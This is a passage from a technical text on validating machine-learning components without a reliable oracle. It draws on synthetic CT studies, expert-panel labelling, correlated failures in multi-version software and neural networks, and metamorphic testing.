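The disagreement at any point equals the synthetic CT's error minus the deformed CT's error. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so neither error in D98% can have a standard deviation above 0.5%. If they are correlated, part of both errors cancels and this limit no longer holds.

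Some of the disagreement can still be assigned to one side. The largest dose differences, about 3%, lay along the patient's outline, and Tulip and colleagues attribute them to anatomical mismatch that remained after the deformation. They give a similar explanation for the patient with the worst results, who was larger and whose soft tissue moved more between scans. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure registration error separately in the test patients. In the training pairs, the bones in the two scans were still about 2 mm apart on average after registration.

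Some of the bone error seems to come from the network itself. Bone averaged 333 Hounsfield units on the synthetic CTs and 373 on the original, undeformed CTs. Shifting a bone by 2 mm hardly changes its average density, so misalignment in the test explains little of this gap. Tulip and colleagues attribute part of it to voxels being resampled when they registered the training images, which means the network learned an error made in preparing its reference. They also report that the deformed CT differed more from the original CT than from the synthetic one, partly because the anatomy had changed and partly because of the resampling. A comparison with the deformed CT alone would therefore have understated the bone error.

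This can happen whenever the same procedure produces both the training and test data. Tahri, Texier and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning model to generate synthetic CT for prostate MR-only radiotherapy*, registered the CTs of 90 patients from three centres to their MRIs and treated the results as ground truth for both training and testing. They kept the bones rigid during the deformation, which removes one source of error. But if the registration consistently misplaced the wall of the rectum, the network would be trained to misplace it too, and the test would count the error as correct.

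### Two references for the same images

A second reference helps to separate the errors. In *Synthetic CT imaging for pelvic and abdominal MR‐only radiotherapy*, Gaban, Pisaturo and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial networks at a Swiss hospital, a released version for the pelvis and a prototype for the abdomen, against two references. The first was a deformed CT, made with registration software that has a reported error of 1.17 ± 0.87 mm. The second was the hospital's clinical standard, in which a different program transfers organ outlines from the CT to the MRI and staff give each organ its average density.

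In the pelvis, target doses on the synthetic CT differed on average by 0.19% from those on the deformed CT and by 0.36% from those on the clinical standard. In the abdomen, 91.5% of points agreed with the deformed CT at 1%/1 mm and 89.4% with the clinical standard. The synthetic CTs were the same in both comparisons, so the differences between the two sets of results must come from the references. The references' agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it seems, because both start from the same CT, taken about 20 minutes apart from the MRI. If gas moved between the scans, both references show it in the wrong place.

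For the image comparison, Gaban and colleagues also edited the deformed CT, which served as the reference. Wherever it showed air and the synthetic CT showed tissue, they replaced the air with the value of water. The pelvic network leaves out air cavities by design, so the edit keeps these omissions from counting as errors. It also hides cases where the software fills a cavity by mistake.

In the main result, doses agreed within 2% in 98.8% of pelvic "cases" and 93.3% of abdominal ones, but each case is a single dose measure and each patient contributes many. All of a patient's measures were within 2% for 17 of 20 pelvic patients and 9 of 15 abdominal ones. The study describes 31 patients but its results count 35, so some may appear more than once. In the abdominal group, all differences above 3% came from two patients with liver tumours near the lungs. Breathing blurs the MRI there, which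 can mislead the network, but it also makes the CT harder to register, so the reference is least reliable for the patients whose results most need checking.

### Outcomes known later

An outcome such as a recurrence, a biopsy result or a collision reflects actual harm and the whole pipeline, but it provides very little information about small errors. Suppose 20% of tumours recur after a correct dose and 25% after a dose that is slightly too low. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about 1,100 patients in each group and years of follow-up, by which time it would probably have replaced the software.

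Outcomes are also often known for only some patients. For example, a network might screen photographs of 100 skin cancers and flag 80, with doctors taking biopsies only from the patients it flags. If 5 of the 20 missed cancers are diagnosed within the year, the hospital counts 80 detections out of 85 known cancers and reports a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 80%. Taking biopsies from a random sample of unflagged patients would correct this, but patients and doctors may not accept it. A prediction that leads to successful treatment can also look like a false alarm afterwards.

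### Panels of experts

When no instrument can settle the question, testers ask experts. They usually begin with independent reading, in which each expert answers without seeing the others' answers. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, three dermatologists each received up to six photographs with the patient's history, listed the possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The experts should not see the component's output either, because it could lead them to repeat its mistakes.

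If the readers disagree, the tester can send the case to adjudication, where the readers discuss it or a senior colleague decides. The tester can instead apply a consensus rule such as a majority vote. Both methods give one label per case. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the most senior person decide the outcome, and a vote discards the minority view even when it is right.

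The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of cases on which two readers agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it with

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If two readers each call 10% of lesions malignant, they agree by chance on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. Another statistic, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently, as 18% in this example, and gives 0.88 for the same answers. A report that says agreement was "0.88" therefore means little unless it names the statistic and says how common each answer was.

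The choice of experts also matters. The nail-disease study *Human expertise or artificial intelligence* measured agreement (AC1) on which cases each rater got right. When the researchers counted alternative diagnoses, AC1 was 0.57 among residents and 0.92 among specialists. The AI systems agreed with one another at 0.66, but their agreement with the dermatologists was below zero, with a wide margin of error. The systems may therefore have tended to succeed and fail together on different cases from the doctors. Agreement within a group is poor evidence of correctness if its members have similar training.

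Even specialists using a microscope often disagree. For *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens differentiating cutaneous high-grade squamous*, six dermatopathologists reviewed 73 tissue samples that were either a skin cancer or a common wart. All six agreed on 43. They split three to three on five, and on four others the majority diagnosed a wart where the original label was cancer. The ties and contradicted labels make up 12% of the test set, so a difference of a few percentage points between two networks could easily come from the labels.

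Testers sometimes keep only the cases with a usable expert answer, but this changes the test. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the images good enough to grade in 318 cases, and the researchers could recover each dermatologist's separate diagnoses for only 78 of those. These 78 had more possible diagnoses and lower expert confidence than the 240 that were dropped. Removing poor photographs probably made the test easier, while keeping only the 78 cases with separate diagnoses made it harder.

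### Keeping the disagreement in the score

A single label per case can also make a component look better than it is. Suppose that for each of 100 similar photographs, 60% of experts diagnose eczema and 40% psoriasis, and that these shares match the true frequencies. A majority vote labels all 100 as eczema, so a network that always outputs eczema scores 100% even though it is right about only 60 patients. Adding experts makes the vote more stable but no more accurate.

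*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues at Google, 2023) distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which comes from unreliable labelling, from inherent uncertainty, which arises when the photograph does not contain enough information. Better training or more readers can reduce annotation uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

Their test used photographs of skin conditions that a classifier had to sort into 419 categories. Several dermatologists gave a ranked list of diagnoses for each case. The earlier method weighted each diagnosis by one divided by its rank, added the weights across dermatologists and took the diagnosis with the highest total as the truth. In one example, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma and four listed haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. Haemangioma scored slightly higher because it ranked higher on several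 lists, so a classifier could be marked correct without mentioning melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with a distribution. A statistical model takes the readers' lists and a setting for how much to trust them, and gives a range of plausible probabilities for each condition. The researchers drew 1,000 samples from that range and treated the most probable condition in each sample as the truth. The share of samples in which the same condition came first measures how certain the label is. To score a classifier, they averaged its accuracy over the samples. In the melanoma example, a classifier whose top three left out melanoma was right in 70% of the samples under one statistical model and 52% under another. A classifier whose top three included both conditions was right in at least 99% under either model.

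They applied this to four classifiers. At a medium level of trust in the readers, the leading diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. Accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the truth was in the classifier's top three, varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable samples. When the classifiers also had to match the second and third most likely conditions, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into three levels of risk helped, but many cases still had no clear level. Accuracy on high-risk cases, the figure a safety assessor would want most, was therefore not well defined.

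Two dermatologists then reviewed the most uncertain cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes by the readers. The review was informal, but it suggests that hiring more readers would not have helped much. A more serious weakness is that the statistical model assumes the readers err independently. If a misleading photograph leads all six readers to the same wrong diagnosis, the model labels the case incorrectly with high certainty. The right level of trust in the readers is also unknown, so the researchers report results across a range of trust levels.

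Simpler methods can also keep the disagreement visible. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends splitting the results by how certain the reference answer is, particularly where experts perform poorly. Comparisons are then more reliable among the high-certainty cases. For endometriosis, where imaging, surgery and tissue analysis often give different answers, *The problem with the ‘truth’* proposes labels that record the spread of opinions instead of a forced yes or no.

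### How errors in the reference distort the score

Suppose a network identifies dangerous skin lesions with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. A panel of experts serves as the reference, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Of 1,000 lesions, 100 are dangerous.

The panel labels 90 of the dangerous lesions correctly and also calls 18 of the 900 harmless ones dangerous, so the reference contains 108 positives. If the network's errors are independent of the panel's, the network flags 95% of the 90, which is 85.5, and 5% of the 18, which is 0.9. Its apparent sensitivity is 86.4 / 108, or 80%. The general formula, with prevalence π, is

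apparent sensitivity = [π·Se·Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] / [π·Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)],

where Se and Sp are the network's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R are those of the reference.

Most of the drop in apparent sensitivity comes from the panel's 18 false positives, which the network correctly rejects and the test counts as misses. The drop is larger when the condition is rare. The same network and panel give an apparent sensitivity of 33% at a prevalence of 1% and 93% at a prevalence of 50%.

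Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the same network misses five dangerous lesions, all of which the panel also missed, and its 45 false alarms include all 18 of the panel's. It then flags every lesion the panel called dangerous, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%.

| Network | True sensitivity / specificity | Apparent sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 83% / 99% |
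| Errors independent of the panel's | 95% / 95% | 80% / 94% |
| Errors shared with the panel | 95% / 95% | 100% / 96% |
| Exact copy of the panel | 90% / 98% | 100% / 100% |

The test ranks a network that exactly copies the panel's judgments above a perfect network. This is a realistic danger when developers train a network on labels from the same experts who later judge it.

A common fix is to have better experts re-examine the cases on which the network and the reference disagree. If the errors are independent, this brings the apparent sensitivity back to about 95%. It doesn't help with the copy, which never disagrees with the panel, so the experts also need to review a random sample of the cases on which both agree. If the panel's error rates are known and the errors are independent, the tester can instead solve the formula for the true sensitivity. When the error rates are unknown, latent-class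 models can sometimes estimate them from the pattern of agreement among several sources.

### Combining sources and recording the gaps

The best combination uses sources that go wrong for different reasons. For synthetic CT, a hospital could use a phantom to check the scanner geometry, the density table and the beam, and Monte Carlo to check the dose calculation. It could use a deformed CT to check the network's performance on ordinary patients, and the original CT to check average bone density. Experts who know the surgical histories can pick out unusual patients for whom a real CT is worth taking. If two sources disagree about a quantity, the hospital should find out why before averaging them, because an average hides which one was wrong and keeps any error they share. Two references made from the same CT provide less evidence than two independent ones.

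The hospital then needs to record the conditions each source covers, the number of independent cases and the questions still open. The study by Tulip and colleagues would give entries like these, assuming a tolerance of 2% on the target dose.

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Female pelvis, same scanners, no implants | 10 patients against a deformed CT, largest target difference 1.3% | Covered, but compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% |
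| Dose near the skin | Differences of about 3%, attributed to registration | Unresolved until a second reference separates the errors |
| Very large patients | One patient, with the lowest agreement | Not covered |
| Metal implants | Excluded from training and testing | Not covered |
| Other scanners or MRI sequences | No cases | Not covered |

"Unresolved" should be a separate status because the hospital has data but cannot tell whether the error comes from the software or the reference. Adding more patients with the same reference would not settle this, but a second registration program or a CT taken immediately after the MRI might. For conditions that are not covered, the hospital has to collect cases or exclude the patients from the intended operating conditions. Gaban and colleagues' hospital currently excludes patients with bone targets in the abdomen, because the software tends to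 draw those bones too small. It also excludes patients with air cavities very close to the target.

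## Checking the component against an independent second method

A partial reference covers only the cases someone has prepared it for. A second method that computes the same quantity can run on every case, including those in routine use, and a disagreement shows that at least one of the two results is wrong. Davis and Weyuker proposed this in 1981 for ordinary software that has no oracle. They suggested that other programmers write a second program to the same specification, solely to test the first, and called it a pseudo-oracle.

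To check a learned component this way, the tester chooses a second method that should fail on different cases from the component, runs both on every case and sets a tolerance for the difference between their results. The tester also has to decide in advance what will happen to a case where the difference exceeds the tolerance.

The tolerance on the difference between the two methods should be set separately from the tolerance on the component, because the difference includes the errors of both methods. Suppose a synthetic CT may change the target dose by at most 2%, and the second method is always accurate to 1%. A difference of up to 1% then guarantees that the component meets its limit, while a difference of 2% could mean that the component is off by 3%. But a stricter tolerance causes more false alarms. If both methods have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation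 of 0.7%, a tolerance of 1% flags about a third of patients and a tolerance of 2% flags about 4%. The component's error exceeds 2% in only 0.4% of patients.

A disagreement does not show which method is wrong, so the simplest response is to move to a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between them disconnected the system, since the crew could land without it. Near Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when its two programs differed. A hospital can fall back on taking a real CT. A car in fast traffic has no equally safe option, because braking for a false alarm can cause a collision. Adding a third method and taking a majority vote would let the car continue, but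 the vote goes wrong whenever two methods make the same mistake.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, by evaluating 15 mostly geometric conditions and combining the results. Each program first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

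The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. The observed number is roughly 100 standard deviations higher.

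About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for either mistake. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the program by the most experienced real-time programmer.

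The experiment used students and one small program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

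Eckhardt and Lee had a theoretical explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two programs from separate teams then fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Unless every input is equally hard, two programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each team's program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025%. They actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as often, even though the teams never communicated.

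Littlewood and Miller extended this model to teams that use different approaches. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between the two difficulty functions, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one approach are easy for the other. A tester should therefore look for a second method whose hard cases differ from the component's, which a second team using the same approach is unlikely to supply.

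*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems that write software. The experiment combined 23 models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures occurred because programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing the outputs of one of those 81 pairs would probably not reveal the errors.

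Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. The others averaged 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The worst trios failed 419 times.

### Networks that fail on the same images

Two networks can misclassify the same images, even though developers do not write their rules and so cannot build the same misunderstanding of geometry into both. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this with small networks that classified handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or small photographs of animals and machines (CIFAR10). They trained the networks in pairs and varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights. They calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 1 if both fail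 on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures are independent.

Pairs of models trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training on separate data lowered the correlation to 0.58 for letters and about 0.65 for photographs, and it stayed at those levels when everything else differed too.

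Gottschalk and colleagues also added a penalty in training for repeating the other network's mistakes. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. Lowering the correlation below 0.3 required a penalty so heavy that the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

The errors coincided most when the networks were confident. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters into eight equal groups by the uncertainty of the two outputs, the correlation was at least 0.96 in the four most confident groups, even for networks with separate training data. For those networks it fell below 0.3 in the least confident group. Mislabelled test images may explain part of this, because two correct networks would both appear to fail on them. Even so, in these experiments confident agreement, which a tester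 would most like to rely on, did not show that the answer was right.

Giving the networks different views had a larger effect. In a third dataset, 3D-MNIST, five networks each saw a flattened image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty. This figure is only loosely comparable with those from the other datasets, because the networks were right on only 70% to 82% of the digits and a poor viewing angle causes errors in one network that the others do not share. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. The results suggest that a tester who wants different failures should change the input before changing the network.

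### Newer and larger models

Researchers have since measured shared errors in much larger models, mainly language models answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures. Replacing a weak second method with a more accurate one can therefore reduce the number of failures while increasing the proportion that both methods share.

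*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports stronger agreement, with models that answered incorrectly choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

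Some of these correlations depend on how researchers measure them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between models estimating unknown quantities, but 0.64 to 0.67 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. A wrong answer key would also make models appear to err together, though removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed little. These figures make independence a poor default assumption for two synthetic CT networks, although none of them measures the correlation between such networks.

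### What a correlation costs

The effect on a check follows from the definition of correlation. If two methods each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, they fail together with probability

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose the component and the second method each fail on 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both fail on 0.0001 + 0.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.6%, of cases. In 10,000 cases, the component then fails on 100, and the second method also fails on about 60 of those. If both give the same wrong answer on those 60, comparing their outputs reveals only the other 40 component failures. The comparison also flags about 40 cases where only the second method fails, so about half of its alarms are false.

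In general, if both methods give the same wrong answer whenever they fail together, the comparison's sensitivity is (1 − ρ)(1 − p). The tester can substitute this value into the formula for failures that a check may miss.

| Correlation of failures | Cases on which both fail | Component failures exposed | Cases without disagreement needed to claim a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% | about 300 |
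| 0.25 | 0.26% | 74% | about 400 |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 40% | about 760 |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 10% | about 3,000 |

Methods that fail together do not always give the same wrong answer. If they agree on 60% of their shared failures, as the language models on HELM did, the comparison at ρ = 0.6 exposes 64% of the component's failures instead of 40%. For a continuous quantity such as dose, the comparison can miss unequal errors if they are in the same direction. If two synthetic CTs both show soft tissue in place of bone, one calculated dose may be 3% too high and the other 2.5% too high, and the patient passes the check because the difference is only 0.5%.

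More testing does not solve this. If developers repair every fault the comparison exposes, the 60 shared failures remain, and the two methods then agree on every case. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for treating the output as correct whenever two programs agreed, because errors both programs shared could go unnoticed.

The tester also has to know ρ, and can measure it only on cases where a trusted reference shows which method failed. As with clustered cases, a run without failures gives no estimate of ρ. Statistical models that infer error rates from agreement among several methods also need an assumption about shared errors.

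### A second network for synthetic CT

Dal Bello, Lapaeva and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-specific quality assurance strategies for synthetic computed tomography in magnetic resonance-only radiotherapy*, tested this kind of check at University Hospital Zurich on patients receiving abdominal treatment on an accelerator with a built-in MRI scanner. They trained the main network on scans from 144 patients and a second network, with a different architecture, on half of those patients. They then examined 20 other patients, five each with ordinary anatomy, air pockets near the target, lung near the target, or an implant overlapping the target. Each of the 20 had a real CT within 30 minutes of the MRI.

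For each patient, the researchers recalculated the approved treatment plan on the main synthetic CT and on four alternative density maps. One map treated the whole body as water, and another assigned a standard density to each of five outlined tissue types. The third was the second network's synthetic CT, and the fourth was the real CT deformed to fit the MRI. The table gives the largest difference in target or organ dose relative to the main synthetic CT, and the maximum time required.

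| Alternative map | Ordinary | Air pockets | Lung | Implant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.0% | 7.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 2 min |
| Standard densities | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 19.5 min |
| Second network | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 7 min |
| Deformed real CT | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 44 min |

The second network agreed with the first within 2% in all 20 patients and took less than 10 minutes, so Dal Bello and colleagues recommend it as a check. The check would have raised no false alarms in this group, but at 95% confidence the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14% of patients. Its sensitivity to faulty synthetic CTs is unknown because the group contained none by the 2% standard, as the main synthetic CTs agreed with the deformed real CTs within 1.8%.

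It is probably low for some faults. Every patient in the second network's training set was also in the first's, and all the scans came from one MRI scanner and one CT scanner. If the scan pairs for those patients were misaligned, both networks could reproduce the same error. Dal Bello and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and suggest using external data, several scanners and entirely separate training sets. That would help with errors in the training data, but both networks would still receive the same MRI. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, a correlation of about 0.6 remained even with separate training data.

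In the implant group, both networks made the same error. They left out the implants, which did not appear on the MRI. In a patient with a metal stent in the duodenum, the dose near the stent differed from the dose on the real CT by up to 2% at individual points. This effect is small, but a larger or denser implant would also be missing from both synthetic CTs, and comparing them would not reveal it. Dal Bello and colleagues conclude that only a real CT is reliable for these patients.

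### Choosing the second method

The most useful second method depends on which failures the tester is looking for. Retraining the same network on the same data takes little effort and can reveal outputs that depend on chance events in training. But the retrained network shares the original's data and design, so it corresponds to the pairs with a correlation above 0.7 in the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues. A different network trained on other data can also reveal faults in the first network's training set, but it can't reveal information that is missing from the MRI.

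A physics calculation is a strong second method when the learned component's own task is a physics calculation. Hospitals already recalculate treatment plans with separate software. According to *A hybrid method to improve efficiency of patient specific SRS and SBRT*, this check used to cover the dose at one point, while newer software can recalculate the full three-dimensional distribution. But a recalculation that starts from the synthetic CT repeats every error in the density map. No comparable calculation can replace the synthetic CT network, because the MRI signal has no direct relation to electron density.

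A crude approximation makes larger errors than a network, but staff can understand them. One patient's lung was 46% denser than the standard value used for everyone, and correcting the density reduced the difference to 3%. A physicist can investigate such a disagreement, whereas a disagreement between two networks is hard to explain. However, a crude check needs a wide tolerance to avoid frequent false alarms. With a 2% limit, the water map would flag patients with air pockets whose synthetic CTs are good. According to Dal Bello and colleagues, standard densities may still be a useful check where no lung tissue is involved.

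Dal Bello and colleagues suggest taking a real CT if the second network and the standard densities both show large deviations. This reduces false alarms, but a fault that only one of the two checks detects would pass. When a real CT is easy to obtain, requiring one after either alarm is safer.

A human reviewer can use information that no network receives, such as the surgical history. People may also fail on different cases than networks do, as the nail-disease study suggested. As on an expert panel, the reviewer should examine the MRI and the records before seeing the network's output.

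| Second method for a synthetic CT | Can reveal | Is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained | Outputs that depend on chance in training | Faults in the training data or design |
| Different network, separate data | Faults specific to one network or training set | Anything the MRI does not show |
| Standard densities | Large density errors | Small errors, implants invisible on MRI |
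| Separate dose calculation | Errors in the planning software | Every error in the density map |
| Human reviewer | Conflicts with the patient's history | Small density errors |
| Cone-beam CT | Errors caused by the MRI | Errors smaller than its own |

A cone-beam CT is an X-ray scan that many treatment machines take to position the patient. It is the most independent check in the table, because it measures the patient again without using the MRI. Dal Bello and colleagues note that hospitals can use it to check a synthetic CT just before the first treatment, but not on an accelerator with a built-in MRI scanner, like theirs. The scan also comes only after the planner has finished the plan.

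### When the vendor also supplies the check

Hospitals often buy both a component and the tool for testing it from the same company. At a conference session, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2019) described vendors selling closed systems that need little work from physicists, together with tools to test them. Buying both saves time, but the tool may rely on the same assumptions as the system it tests.

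Smith, Blasi and colleagues (2025), in *AAPM Task Group Report 332*, give guidance for these "black box" systems, including the machine-learning algorithms already common in planning software. They consider it critical to establish that the vendor's own validation is independent. The physicist also has to determine which parts of the system are unknown, and whether a vendor's tool is a service tool or a true quality assurance tool. A service tool may confirm only that the equipment is in the state the vendor intended, not that this state is right for the hospital's patients. An AAPM guideline on linear accelerators likewise requires physicists to verify a vendor's tools against an independent system before clinical use. It adds that vendors' tests often leave out safety checks, such as whether the door interlock works.

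If a vendor sells a synthetic CT network with a second network to check it, the hospital should ask whether the two share training patients, registration software, image preprocessing or the table that converts Hounsfield units to density. Different brand names are not enough to show that the networks are independent. Kim and colleagues found two language models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship between them, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

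The hospital can also test the check by planting errors. If staff replace bone with soft tissue in the finished synthetic CT, the check should raise an alarm, because only one of the two images has changed. An alarm confirms that the comparison software works, but not that the two networks are free of shared errors. To look for shared errors, staff have to run both networks on MRIs of difficult anatomy, such as an open skull, from patients who also have a real CT. If the hospital has no such cases and the vendor does not disclose what the networks share, agreement is evidence only against faults that affect one of them, such as a corrupted image file.

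## Testing properties that every correct output must have

A tester can know how two outputs of a component should relate without knowing the correct value of either. If staff move an MRI 1 cm to the left within its image grid, the synthetic CT generated from it should also move 1 cm to the left and otherwise stay the same. If it doesn't, at least one of the two synthetic CTs is wrong. This test doesn't rely on a second method for comparison, so it can catch some of the faults that two networks share and that comparing them would miss.

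In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs follow a known rule, called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) gives the simple example of a program whose output should double when its input doubles. Patel and Hierons found more research on metamorphic testing than on any other way of testing programs without an oracle, a trusted means of judging whether an output is correct. Two other tests need only one output. A tester can check the output against physical limits, or use it to recompute the signal that the instrument measured and compare the result with the actual measurement.

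### Finding relations and confirming them

Relations come from knowledge of the domain, such as geometry, physics or medicine. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, drew up 12 candidate relations for models that predict how intensive-care patients will fare, most of them taken from clinical guidelines. If f is the component, x the original input, x′ the changed input and ε the tolerance, each relation has one of three forms:

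- f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε, if the change should not lower the output
- f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε, if the change should not raise it
- |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε, if the change should make no difference.

For a predicted risk between 0 and 1, they set ε to 0.01 in the first two forms and 0.05 in the third.

Wu and colleagues also propose five checks before anyone relies on a relation. The relation should cite an authoritative source, at least 80% of the clinicians who review it should agree with it, and it should hold in real patient data. The changed input must describe a patient who could exist, and the relation must fit one of the three forms. They have not yet done the clinician review or the comparison with patient data.

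Their pilot study shows why those two checks matter. They trained three models on a heart disease data set of 303 patients and tested them on 61. The models ranked patients well, giving a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than one without it 85% to 90% of the time. But in 77% to 87% of cases they broke the rule that a larger ST depression, an abnormality on the heart trace, should not lower the predicted risk. The models may be at fault, but when three different models break the same rule for most patients, the tester should also suspect the data. For example, reversed outcome labels would produce this pattern without lowering the ranking score.

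Another relation required the prediction to stay the same when the patient's recorded sex was swapped, and the models violated it in 28% to 87% of cases. Men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women, so a model may be right to change its prediction. A violation therefore proves that either the component or the relation is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

### Shifting and rotating a scan

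For synthetic CT, hospital staff could move a patient's head MRI 10 mm to the left within the image grid and run the network on both versions. They would then move the second synthetic CT back by 10 mm, apply the same beams to both images and compare the doses. To test rotation, they would turn the MRI by 3° and turn the resulting synthetic CT back before comparing doses.

The relation is exact for a shift by a whole number of voxels, provided no anatomy leaves the image, because the shift moves every value without changing it. A rotation requires interpolation, which blurs the MRI slightly. A 90° turn would be a poor test because patients don't lie that way in the scanner. Mirroring is reasonable for a head but puts the liver on the wrong side of an abdomen. Moving the actual patient by 10 mm is a different test from shifting the image, because the scanner's distortion varies with position.

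To set the tolerance, staff first measure the variation that the test itself introduces. They rotate a finished synthetic CT by 3° and back, then recalculate the dose without running the network again. If the mean target dose varies with a standard deviation of 0.1%, a tolerance of 0.5% would cause few false alarms and still be much stricter than the 2% limit for clinical use.

If the two doses differ by d, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more, because two smaller errors could not add up to d. A violation of 0.5% proves only that one dose is off by at least 0.25%. The doses must differ by more than 4% to prove that the network's error exceeds the 2% limit. Smaller violations are still worth investigating, because they show that the calculated dose depends on where the head lies in the image, and the effect may be larger in another patient.

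Staff record the patient, the change, the software version and both doses for every test, including those that pass. The hospital counts twenty shifted copies of one scan as one patient when it estimates how often the network fails.

### Mirroring and altering a street scene

*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of mirroring a driving camera's image and checking that each detected object moves to the mirrored position. If a car occupies pixels 1,100 to 1,300 in an image 1,920 pixels wide, it should occupy pixels 620 to 820 after mirroring. A tester might allow an error of 5 pixels at each edge, which is about 10 cm at a distance of 40 m for a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The estimated distance to the car should also stay the same, for example within 0.5 m. This test is wrong for a network that reads signs, because mirrored text is not valid, and for a planner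 that follows traffic rules, because the mirrored traffic drives on the other side of the road.

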